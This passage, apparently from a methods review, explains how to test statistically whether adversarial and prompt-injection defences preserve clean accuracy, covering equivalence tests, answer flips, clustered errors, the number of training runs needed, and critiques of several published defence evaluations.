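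The advantage can be larger for language models. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use McNemar's test to check whether compression has damaged a model. They calculate that, for two models with about 50% accuracy that disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times too large. The unpaired test isn't reliably cautious, though. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) found that it can produce too many false positives in some situations, and advised never using it.

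Dietterich compared learning algorithms rather than finished models. Of the five tests he studied, only McNemar's had an acceptable false-positive rate for algorithms that researchers can run only once. When they can run an algorithm ten times, he recommends a test that uses five random splits of the data into halves, with the algorithm trained once on each half, partly because this test measures how much the result depends on the training set.

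The number of items a team needs depends on how often the two models disagree. If their true accuracies are equal, an equivalence test at the 5% level has 80% power with roughly

n = 8.6 · (share of items only one model gets right) / δ²

With the example's disagreement rate of 5.7% and a margin of 0.01, n is about 4,900. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tabulates the required number of items for popular benchmarks, but uses a factor of 6.2 instead of 8.6. That factor is correct for a non-inferiority test, but equivalence requires both one-sided tests to succeed, so Singh's item counts give an equivalence test only about 60% power. The tables still show that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs about a third as many items as the easier MMLU, because compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 4.8% of GPQA items and 14.0% of MMLU items.

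### Resampling, and items that come in groups

The paired bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. In the image example, a program draws 10,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes Δ from both models' answers to those images. After several thousand draws, the middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval. The program must keep the two answers to each image together, because drawing separately for each model loses the pairing. The bootstrap also works for partial credit and for measures such as calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. It can mislead when the two models rarely disagree. If they agree on all 100 test items, every draw gives a difference of zero and the interval has no width, yet models that disagree on 3% of items would produce that result about 5% of the time.

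McNemar's test and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that the items are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authority, meets this condition within each comparison by using 45 independently written pairs of scenarios. Many benchmarks don't meet it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. If a defence garbles a passage, the model may get all the questions about it wrong.

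The paper recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. A group counts as one observation if its items always succeed or fail together, and clustering makes no difference if they are unrelated. Even a weak correlation can change the conclusion. Suppose the 10,000 items in the example were questions in groups of ten, and the changes within a group had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimate would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the 90% interval would widen to between −1.04 and 0.04. The data would no longer show either a loss or equivalence.

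A clustered bootstrap draws whole passages, tasks or conversations instead of single questions, but no method works well with very few groups. In Bhowmik's study, the anomaly detector seemed to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, and the bootstrap interval excluded zero. That bootstrap drew questions within each of the five conversations, so the interval didn't account for variation between conversations. A sign-flip test with the conversation as the unit gave a p-value of 0.125, and McNemar's test gave 0.15. With five conversations, the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625, so it could not have found any result significant at the 0.05 level.

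### Equal accuracy, different answers

In the image example, accuracy changed by only half a point, but 570 images switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes flips. It compares language models with versions compressed by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Across six compression methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

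The flips nearly cancel even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so small disturbances change those more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation, which suggests that compression can damage a model even when its multiple-choice score stays stable.

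Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of flipped items was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, but the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy extends almost 7 percentage points in each direction. Identical accuracy on this test would therefore not support a claim of equivalence at any margin a developer is likely to want.

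Kübler and colleagues object that flips also happen when the model hasn't changed. Rerunning a model with the same command flipped 1.3% of its scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. Flip rates also predicted lost accuracy poorly. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had a detectable accuracy loss, of 0.8 points. Flips are therefore unsuitable as a test of clean accuracy, but they are still relevant if someone claims that the defended model can replace the original without users noticing, because accuracy doesn't measure that.

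A flip count therefore needs to be compared with the number of flips that occur without any intervention. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose among options, measures this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders. For a defence that requires training, the equivalent is to train a second undefended model from another seed. If errors vary almost independently between runs, as Jordan found on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 0.15 points implies that two undefended models differ on about 450 of 10,000 images. Most of the 570 changes in the example could therefore come from retraining alone.

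### Some classes lose far more than others

An average can also hide a large loss in one part of the data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, separately for each class. The table gives the two hardest classes and the two easiest, with errors in per cent and changes in percentage points:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Clean difference | Fall in error under attack |
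|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | −23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | −16.9 | 33.5 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | −4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | −2.9 | 59.2 |

Clean accuracy fell eight times as much on cat images as on ship images, and cat images gained far less adversarial protection. The pattern also appeared with another architecture, another dataset and randomized smoothing.

Xu and colleagues explain the unequal loss across classes with two overlapping classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, suppose the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best clean boundary is at −0.34, with errors of 4.8% on the compact class and 12.1% on the spread-out one. If an attacker can move each point by 1, the best robust boundary is at 0.24. On clean points, this boundary lowers the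 compact class's error to 1.3% and raises the spread-out class's to 18.9%, so the average error rises by only 1.6 points. In this model the easier, compact class gains accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 even cars and ships lost accuracy. The model therefore explains the inequality but not the whole loss.

Researchers have tried to even out the losses across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* proposes limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average, and *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement in fairness. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the results of such methods as unsatisfying.

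A defended model can meet a margin on average accuracy and still fail users who depend on one class, but testing each class separately takes much more data. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. At the disagreement rate in the image example, the 90% interval for one class would extend about 1.2 points either side of the estimate, so a class could not meet a 1-point margin even if its estimated difference were zero.

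### Claims that cover several benchmarks

If a paper claims that a defence preserves performance on each of five benchmarks, the null hypothesis is that the defence causes a loss of δ or more on at least one of them. Rejecting it requires ruling out such a loss on every benchmark. Each benchmark can be tested at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because if the defence does cause a loss of at least δ on some benchmark, that benchmark passes at most 5% of the time, and so all five pass together at most 5% of the time.

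Requiring a defence to pass every benchmark reduces the overall power of the test. With 80% power on each of five independent benchmarks, a harmless defence would pass all five only 33% of the time. For it to pass all five 80% of the time, each benchmark's test would need almost 96% power.

Tests designed to detect damage work the other way round. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks, each able to detect a loss somewhere. One pools all the questions, another uses the largest standardised drop on a single benchmark, and the third combines the separate p-values. For one 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average loss of 0.11 points, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.014, probably because pooling diluted a loss concentrated in one benchmark. A non-significant result from any of these tests would not show that performance was preserved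 on every benchmark.

A team can instead make a claim about the average across benchmarks, provided it says so and fixes the weights in advance. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because the average can rise while accuracy on one benchmark falls. With equal weights, a defence that adds 2 points on each of four benchmarks and loses 5 on the fifth improves the average by 0.6 points.

### Similar win rates against a third model

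Open-ended prompts often have no single correct answer, so researchers may ask a strong language model to judge which of two answers is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a reference model's. StruQ and SecAlign are defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions hidden in its input data. Their papers measured the win rates of defended and undefended models against the same older reference model. The rates were similar, and the papers concluded that the defences preserved the models' usefulness.

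Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that a defended model can match its undefended baseline's win rate against a weak reference and still give worse answers. If the reference's answers deserve 3 out of 10, the defended model's 6 and the undefended model's 9, both models win every time, although the defence has made every answer worse. Jia and colleagues add that the two models may be equally poor. That would be a reason not to deploy either, but it wouldn't contradict a claim that the defence does not reduce answer quality.

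They then compared the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly with the original. Equally good models would each win about half the time, but StruQ won 21.6% and SecAlign 36.4%. They also scored all three models against known answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Seven language tasks (700 prompts) | MMLU questions (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
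| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Jia and colleagues report no confidence intervals. On the 200 MMLU questions, an unpaired 95% interval for a loss of 0.10 would barely exclude zero, while the losses on the 700 prompts are too large to be chance. Their baseline is Meta's original model, so some of the loss may come from further fine-tuning in general rather than from the defence. Fine-tuning the original model on only the same clean examples would show how much.

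## How many training runs does a claim of equivalence need?

Each training run can take hours or weeks of computation, so a team should work out beforehand how many runs an equivalence test needs to have a good chance of succeeding. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for this number, which depends on the margin, the true difference in clean accuracy and how much accuracy varies between runs.

### Variation from runs and variation from items

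Knopov and Shvai split the measured score of a run into three parts:

measured score = average for the training method + run effect + item noise

The run effect is the difference between this model's true score, over all inputs of the kind tested, and the average for its training method. Its variance is σ². Item noise arises because a test set is a finite sample of those inputs, and its variance is v. If each run has its own fresh test set, and both methods have the same variances, then with n runs per method

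variance of the estimated Δ = 2(σ² + v)/n

A test set ten times as large divides v by ten but leaves σ² unchanged. Once v is small, only more runs can make the estimate much more precise.

How much a larger test set helps therefore depends on the size of σ, which Jordan estimated separately from item noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points on the test set but only 0.033 points over the underlying distribution. With 100,000 test images instead of 10,000, the 0.15 would fall to about 0.06. For fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 over the distribution, so more test items would barely help. Both results are for ordinary training, and adversarially trained models could resemble either.

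All runs usually share one test set. The sample variance of their scores, s², then already includes everything that makes runs differ on those items, and Knopov and Shvai show that a team should use s² alone. Adding a separate estimate of v would count noise that a fixed test set doesn't produce. On SST-2, a test of whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, 25 BERT models all got the same 82% of items right, so their accuracies varied less than they would have on independent test sets. Adding v there would raise the required number of runs from 5 to 20.

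When every training run is scored on the same test set, the result applies only to that test set. If a defence happens to suit those items, more runs won't reveal it. Resampling the items can account for chance in their selection, but only other benchmarks can show whether the result extends to other kinds of data.

### The formula for runs per method

With n runs per method and a run-to-run standard deviation of s, the standard error of Δ is s√(2/n). An equivalence test at the 5% level succeeds if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, so the estimate has to be closer to zero than δ − 1.645·SE. If the true difference is zero, the estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, therefore,

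δ − 1.645·SE = 1.282·SE, which gives δ = 2.926·SE

Substituting s√(2/n) for SE and solving for n gives

n ≈ 17.1 · s²/δ²

Halving the margin or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed. If the two groups have different variances, their average replaces s².

This version of the formula treats s as known. A correction based on the t distribution usually adds a run or two when n is small. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, the corrected formula was accurate with five or more runs per method whenever power was at least 20%. They advise using five runs per method when the formula gives a smaller number.

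A true difference of zero is the cheapest case. If the defence really lowers accuracy by d points, the estimate has only δ − d points of room before it reaches the margin. The number of runs for a non-inferiority test with 80% power is then

n ≈ 12.4 · s²/(δ − d)²

which grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

### Two runs where twelve were needed

Knopov and Shvai developed the formula after one of them compared two ways of training joint energy-based models, which combine a classifier with a generative model. The comparison used AUROC to measure how well each model distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image of another kind gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

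With two runs per method, the average AUROCs differed by 0.0056, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33).

The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. In a simulation with the same variation between runs, two identical methods passed the test about 3% of the time. For 80% power, the study would have needed 12 runs per method if the methods were identical. If the true difference equals the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42 runs per method.

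These numbers are rough because four runs are too few to estimate the variance well. Even if both methods vary equally, the 95% interval for the variance means each method could need anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs.

### Collections with many runs

Knopov and Shvai ran a firmer test of the formula on two public collections of models. One has 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their seed. The other has 25 separately pretrained BERT models fine-tuned on several language tasks, including MNLI and RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

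| Collection | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks | 1.36 | 33 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.21 | 5 (raised from 3) |
| BERT on SST-2 | 0.49 | 5 |
| BERT on RTE | 6.09 | 636 |

Fine-tuning on RTE is unstable, and the test has only 277 items. Even a 5-point margin would take 27 runs per method.

The formula predicted success rates well. At a margin of 1.73 points, it requires 12 CIFAR-10 runs per method and predicts 83% power. When Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two random groups of 12 runs from the collection, 79% of the comparisons showed equivalence.

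The study also compared networks trained with the optimisers Adam and SGD. Using ten pairs of runs, it established that the two groups' average accuracies were within 1 point of each other. It would have reached the same conclusion from 4% of the possible sets of two of those pairs, and from 7% of the possible sets of five.

The two runs in each pair shared a seed, which makes a comparison more precise only if seeds that give better results for one method tend to do so for the other. Here the correlation was −0.23, so a new paired experiment would need 18 pairs (36 runs), compared with 14 unpaired runs per method (28 runs). However, this correlation was estimated from only ten pairs, and the true value could easily be zero.

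### How much do adversarially trained models vary?

None of these models has an adversarial defence, and measurements for defended models are scarce. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies between 82.30% and 82.52%. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained several kinds of defended model three times each, including models with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs. The last column is a minimum, because it assumes that the undefended runs don't vary at all:

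| Source | Defence and dataset | Runs | Standard deviation of clean accuracy (points) | Runs per group for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annealing Self-Distillation* | Standard, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.09 | 5 |
| Ye and colleagues | Standard, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 3 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Ye and colleagues | Standard, CIFAR-10, larger network | 3 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Ye and colleagues | TRADES, CIFAR-10, lowest robustness weight | 3 | 1.84 | 29 |
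| Ye and colleagues | Standard, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 1.37 | 17 |
| Ye and colleagues | AWP, ImageNet-100 | 3 | 1.90 | 31 |

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If accuracies are normally distributed, a measured value of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.24 to 3.0. Ye and colleagues also tested each model at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Clean accuracy can differ between checkpoints, so selecting them this way may have added to the variation.

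Claims about small groups of classes need more runs. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, the standard deviation was 0.27 points over all classes but 0.68 points over the rarest. Testing the rarest classes against the same margin would therefore take about six times as many runs, unless the minimum of five applies.

The defended runs in the invented ten-run example had a standard deviation of 0.82 points, which is within the range of these measurements. The two groups' variances averaged 0.3575. With a 1-point margin and a true difference of zero, the formula gives 17.1 × 0.3575 = 6.1, so the team would need about 7 runs per method. If the true loss is the 0.8 points it measured, non-inferiority would take about 110. The next table gives the number of runs per method for non-inferiority at other margins, without the t correction and with a minimum of five:

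| Margin | No true loss | True loss of 0.4 points | True loss of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 18 | 443 | impossible |
| 1 point | 5 | 13 | 111 |
| 2 points | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For small images, this is feasible. Ye and colleagues' standard adversarial training took 44 seconds per epoch on one H100 processor, or about two and a half hours for 200 epochs. Seven defended runs would take 17 hours, and 110 runs would take 270 hours. A team that expects a real loss of 0.8 points may still do better to report the size of the loss than to spend 270 hours showing that it is below 1 point.

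### Runs that fail outright

The formula works best when accuracies cluster around one value, but some forms of adversarial training occasionally fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studied fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. Sometimes the model suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. With one method, this happened in half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

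A run in which the defence fails can make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller. In the simplest fast method, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Averaging such a run with successful ones would raise the defended group's mean clean accuracy because the defence had stopped working.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES can also produce very different models when only the seed changes. With some seeds, robust accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack than under the weaker attack used to choose the checkpoint. A team should therefore test every run with a strong attack and report how many runs had this problem.

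Even if five runs all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Knopov and Shvai warn that when rare failures cause a large average loss, five runs per method will often include no failures, so the test can wrongly show equivalence far more than 5% of the time.

### Why pilots lead to studies that are too small

A team rarely knows s before it starts training. Knopov and Shvai suggest estimating it from a pilot of four to six runs per method, using the formula to calculate how many runs the test needs, and then training fresh runs for the test. Reusing the pilot runs in the test would make the size of the study depend on the data being tested, so the team would have to check separately that the 5% error rate still holds.

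They tried this procedure on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks, with five pilot runs per method and a 1-point margin. Both groups came from the same collection, so their true difference was zero.

| How the team sets the number of runs | Median runs per method | Studies that showed equivalence | Average total runs, including any pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 33 | 80% | 66 |
| Pilot estimate | 24 | 60% | 77 |
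| Upper bound from the pilot | 39 | 78% | 121 |

Two-thirds of the pilots led to a study that was too small. One reason is that a sample variance falls below the true value more often than above it, although occasional large overestimates keep its average correct. Those overestimates don't make up for the lost power, because extra runs can raise power only from 80% towards 100%, while too few runs can reduce it almost to zero. With normally distributed accuracies, this problem alone lowered the success rate to 69%.

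The other reason is that some of these networks came from unusually bad runs, the worst of them 8 points below the median. A pilot of ten runs includes none of the worst 5% about 60% of the time, so a typical pilot makes training look less variable than it is.

The correction replaces the pilot variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80% confidence interval. If accuracies are normally distributed with equal variances, this bound is about 1.74 times the estimate with five runs per method. The true variance should then fall below the bound in 80% of pilots, but on the CIFAR-10 collection it did so in only 61%, because of the bad runs.

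If the team in the invented example treated its ten runs as a pilot, it would need a larger correction factor, roughly 2.3, because its data have only about 4.5 degrees of freedom. The team would then plan for about 14 new runs per method instead of 7, or about 250 instead of 110 if it expected a true loss of 0.8 points.

### When a model can be trained only once

One run per method gives no sample variance, so the tests on runs can't be done. Having only one run is usual for large language models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of such models, estimates that training them with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million.

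The simplest solution is to limit the claim to the two finished models and compare them item by item, with McNemar's test or the corresponding equivalence test.

If the defence only fine-tunes an existing model or adds a small classifier, a team can repeat that stage alone. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains the base version of a classifier that detects attacks on AI agents with four seeds, and reports clean performance with a standard deviation and a 95% interval. Variation from fine-tuning can be large. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed of a fine-tuning recipe, scores on 1,000 items varied by roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points.

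Repeating only the fine-tuning supports a claim about only the pretrained model used. In Knopov and Shvai's BERT collection, the pretraining seed accounted for about 38% of the variance on SST-2 and MNLI and 13% on RTE. The rest came mostly from fine-tuning, but a claim about pretrained models in general would require repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning.

A team that changes pretraining can repeat the most important comparison and run the others once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the new method improved on it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The improvement varied less across seeds than the scores did, so pairing the runs by seed helped.

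Another option is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times on different data. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between full training runs, because all three versions shared the first 90% of their training.

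The checkpoints saved during a single run also give some indication of how much scores vary between runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten different initialisations and ten data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between a run's final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint scores can therefore identify the noisiest benchmarks, but a high correlation doesn't make the two standard deviations equal. To estimate one from the other, a team would first have to measure how they are related on smaller models.

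Finally, a team can borrow a standard deviation from similar models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initialisation. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent, with some outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was fixed. The borrowed value therefore depends on which models it comes from, and a defended model may vary more than any of these.

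Jordan also derived a lower bound on the variance of accuracy between runs that can be calculated without repeating the training. For a classifier with k classes and m test items, the variance should be at least the error rate divided by m·k. The bound assumes that when a given share of runs assigns a class to a group of items, about the same share of those items belongs to that class. For a two-class detector with a 5% error rate on 1,000 items, the standard deviation would be at least 0.5 percentage points.

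With one run per method, the test has 80% power under the formula only if the margin is at least 4.1 times the standard deviation, or about 2 points for this detector. The team should also state how small the standard deviation must be for its conclusion to hold. For example, if the single defended model is 0.3 points less accurate than the undefended one, the 90% interval stays within a 1-point margin only if the true standard deviation is below 0.3 points.

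## How well do published claims of unchanged clean performance hold up?

To judge a claim of unchanged clean performance, a reader needs to know its exact wording, the baseline, the sample and the test. These determine the largest loss consistent with the data, which is the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference in clean accuracy (defended minus undefended).

Defence papers that infer unchanged clean accuracy from a non-significant Welch's t-test are hard to find. One paper from 2022 partly does so, and several from 2026 use other tests or none. These are too few cases to show how common their mistakes are in the field.

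### Testing for equivalence only after finding a difference

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, studied whether two protections interfere when a developer applies both to one model. One was a way to prove ownership, such as a watermark, which trains the model to give preset answers to secret inputs. The other was either adversarial training or differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. They compared ten runs of each combination with five runs of each protection alone, and counted an accuracy drop of more than 10 points as a conflict.

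The analysis began with Welch's t-test for a difference and went on to an equivalence test, with a 10-point margin, only if the difference was significant. Otherwise, the combination passed without an equivalence test. This order exempts noisy comparisons from the equivalence test, although they are the most likely to fail it.

Szyller and Asokan's choice of baseline also limits what their results show. On CIFAR-10, privately trained models had 38% accuracy with and without a watermark, while an unprotected model had 92%. They correctly write that there is not enough evidence of a difference between the watermarked and unwatermarked private models, but then conclude that accuracy "remains high in all cases". Their baseline is suitable for testing whether the watermark does further harm, but it leaves out the 54 points already lost to private training.

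With adversarial training, the equivalence test failed at the 10-point margin on two datasets, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.07. They then tried an 11-point margin, got p-values of 0.005 and 0.002, and concluded that accuracy had not fallen enough to count as a conflict. The two p-values for CIFAR-10 imply an estimated loss of about 9 points with a standard error of about half a point, so the data are consistent with a loss of just over 10 points. They could have reported that bound without changing the margin.

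### Equal scores in 400 robot episodes

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a defence against printed patches that confuse a robot's vision. The defence uses the robot's joint sensors to work out where its arm should appear in the camera image, then checks whether the model's visual features place it there. If they don't, it masks the suspicious parts of the image.

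Wang and colleagues claim that the defence improves success under attack while "preserving clean task performance". They tested two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0, on the four task suites of the LIBERO simulator. The baseline is the same model without the defence, which is a good match. These are the successes in 100 clean episodes per suite:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Total of 400 |
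|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, undefended | 78 | 73 | 68 | 53 | 272 |
| OpenVLA, defended | 79 | 73 | 65 | 55 | 272 |
| π0, undefended | 95 | 95 | 93 | 85 | 368 |
| π0, defended | 94 | 94 | 94 | 85 | 367 |

The published results for OpenVLA and π0 include no statistical test or confidence interval. For OpenVLA, the estimated difference in clean performance is exactly zero, but an unpaired 95% interval extends about 6.5 points either side. The 90% intervals include losses of up to 5.4 points for OpenVLA and 3.4 points for π0. A claim about a single suite would have much weaker support. On the Goal suite, the 95% interval for OpenVLA runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 10.

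The defence could reduce clean performance because it acts on some clean inputs. With OpenVLA, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of clean camera frames. If false alarms were independent, about 82% of 100-frame episodes would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain episodes, so the true share may be much lower.

Whether a 5.4-point loss would matter depends on how often attacks occur. Under one typical attack, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 64%. If all failures are equally harmful, a true loss of 5.4 points would outweigh that benefit if fewer than 8% of episodes were attacked.

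Showing that the loss is below 2 points would take about 9,400 unpaired episodes per condition if the true difference is zero. If both conditions started from the same simulated scenes and only 5% of outcomes changed, about 1,100 pairs would be enough. Wang and colleagues may be able to get a much tighter bound by comparing their existing episodes in pairs, if the scenes match. They also tested a real robot, which succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials without the defence, but they report no clean trials with the defence.

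### "Statistically indistinguishable" language models

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) defend language models against instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The application labels each piece of text by its source, and the modified model attends much less to text from untrusted sources. To measure clean performance, they gave the defended and original models 805 open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and asked Claude Sonnet 5 which answer was better. They adjusted the win rates for answer length, and 50% means the two models are equally good. Unlike the original StruQ and SecAlign evaluations, this one compares the two models directly.

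Zhang and colleagues call their architecture "statistically indistinguishable from an undefended model". They cite overlapping confidence intervals but don't print them. The intervals in the table are approximate and don't include the length adjustment. The last column shows models fine-tuned on the same data without the new architecture.

| Base model | Defended model's win rate | Approximate 95% interval | Fine-tuning alone |
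|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 49.5% | 46.0 to 53.0 | 57.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 48.8% | 45.3 to 52.3 | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 57.5 to 64.3 | 60.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 39.3 to 46.1 | 28.0% |

Only the first two models fit the description. The defended Qwen is distinguishably better than the original, and the defended Mistral is distinguishably worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the Mistral loss but attribute it to that model's fragility. They also write that LLaMA's win rate is at or above 50%, although their table gives 48.8%, and the data are consistent with a true rate of about 46%.

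They make the same claim relative to the fine-tuned models without the new architecture, which are the better baseline for isolating its effect. For LLaMA, the two win rates differ by 9.3 points, nearly four standard errors, and the approximate intervals don't overlap. Fine-tuning seems to have improved LLaMA's answers, and adding the architecture seems to have cancelled the improvement, leaving a win rate close to 50% that looks like no effect. The architecture appears to help Mistral, but some of this difference between models could be chance, because each condition apparently had only one training run.

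The choice of prompts probably matters more than any of these differences. AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary user requests, with little or no untrusted text for the defence to suppress. Zhang and colleagues concede that the defence suppresses legitimate text labelled as untrusted just as fully as an injected instruction. Clean tasks that depend on such text, like summarising a web page, are the most likely to suffer, and AlpacaEval doesn't include them.

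### Failing to reject as confirmation

Attackers can hide malware in the last few bits of a model's weights, where it barely affects the model's answers. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) remove it by overwriting those bits. They list 13 null hypotheses. The one they call the most critical test in the paper is that the defence lowers the share of hidden bits an attacker recovers by exactly 50 percentage points, from 100% to the level of guessing.

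Foundjem and colleagues tested five attack variants, got a p-value of 0.745, and write that failing to reject the hypothesis "confirms" their theory. A non-significant result can't confirm a theory, but an equivalence test on the same five results would have supported it. The average reduction is 49.94 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 49.6 to 50.3, so it is within half a point of 50 if the five results count as independent. Their proof that overwriting every target digit leaves no trace of the malware in those digits is stronger support than either test.

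Another of their comparisons shows why the p-value is a poor guide. Over eight combinations of model and malware, GrayShield's reduction averaged 49.72 points with a standard deviation of 0.54. The figures for a rival, PatternMask, were 50.00 and 2.64. The p-values are about 0.2 for GrayShield and close to 1 for PatternMask. If a high p-value counted as confirmation, PatternMask's result would be better supported than GrayShield's, even though its 90% interval is about five times as wide.

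These tests concern the malware. Foundjem and colleagues also claim an impact on clean accuracy below 1%, based on 512 test items per model and one random seed. They argue that this sample can reliably detect changes below 1% because one item is worth only 0.195 points. That is the smallest change the score can show, but chance can easily move the score by several items. Even if a model's score stayed the same, the 90% interval for the change would stay within 1 point of zero only if no more than nine of the 512 answers had switched between right and wrong. The claim may well be true, since overwriting the digits barely changes the weights, but confirming it requires knowing how many answers switched.

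The GrayShield paper applies Welch's t-test to accuracy only to compare the size of GrayShield's accuracy change with those of two rival defences. The reported numbers also seem inconsistent. A standardised difference of 0.42 with eight results per defence would give a p-value of about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.009.

### Claims with a stated bound

Lin and colleagues tested their purifier claims more carefully, checking stated bounds on held-out inputs. They wanted to draw several separate conclusions, so they used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of one or more false confirmations to 5%. The correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on.

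The 8-point bound on the loss of clean performance is loose, but readers can apply a stricter one to the published intervals. An operator who can tolerate a loss of up to 2 points could accept DiffCAP, whose held-out interval extends to a loss of 1.7 points, but not SSNI, whose interval extends to 4.8.

In the backdoor study *TARE*, Xu and colleagues make it a rule to report a null result as an interval, "never as a proven zero". They count each complete repeat of the poisoning, training and defence as one observation. They report that one of nine intervals excluded zero in their check on twins with no poisoned images.

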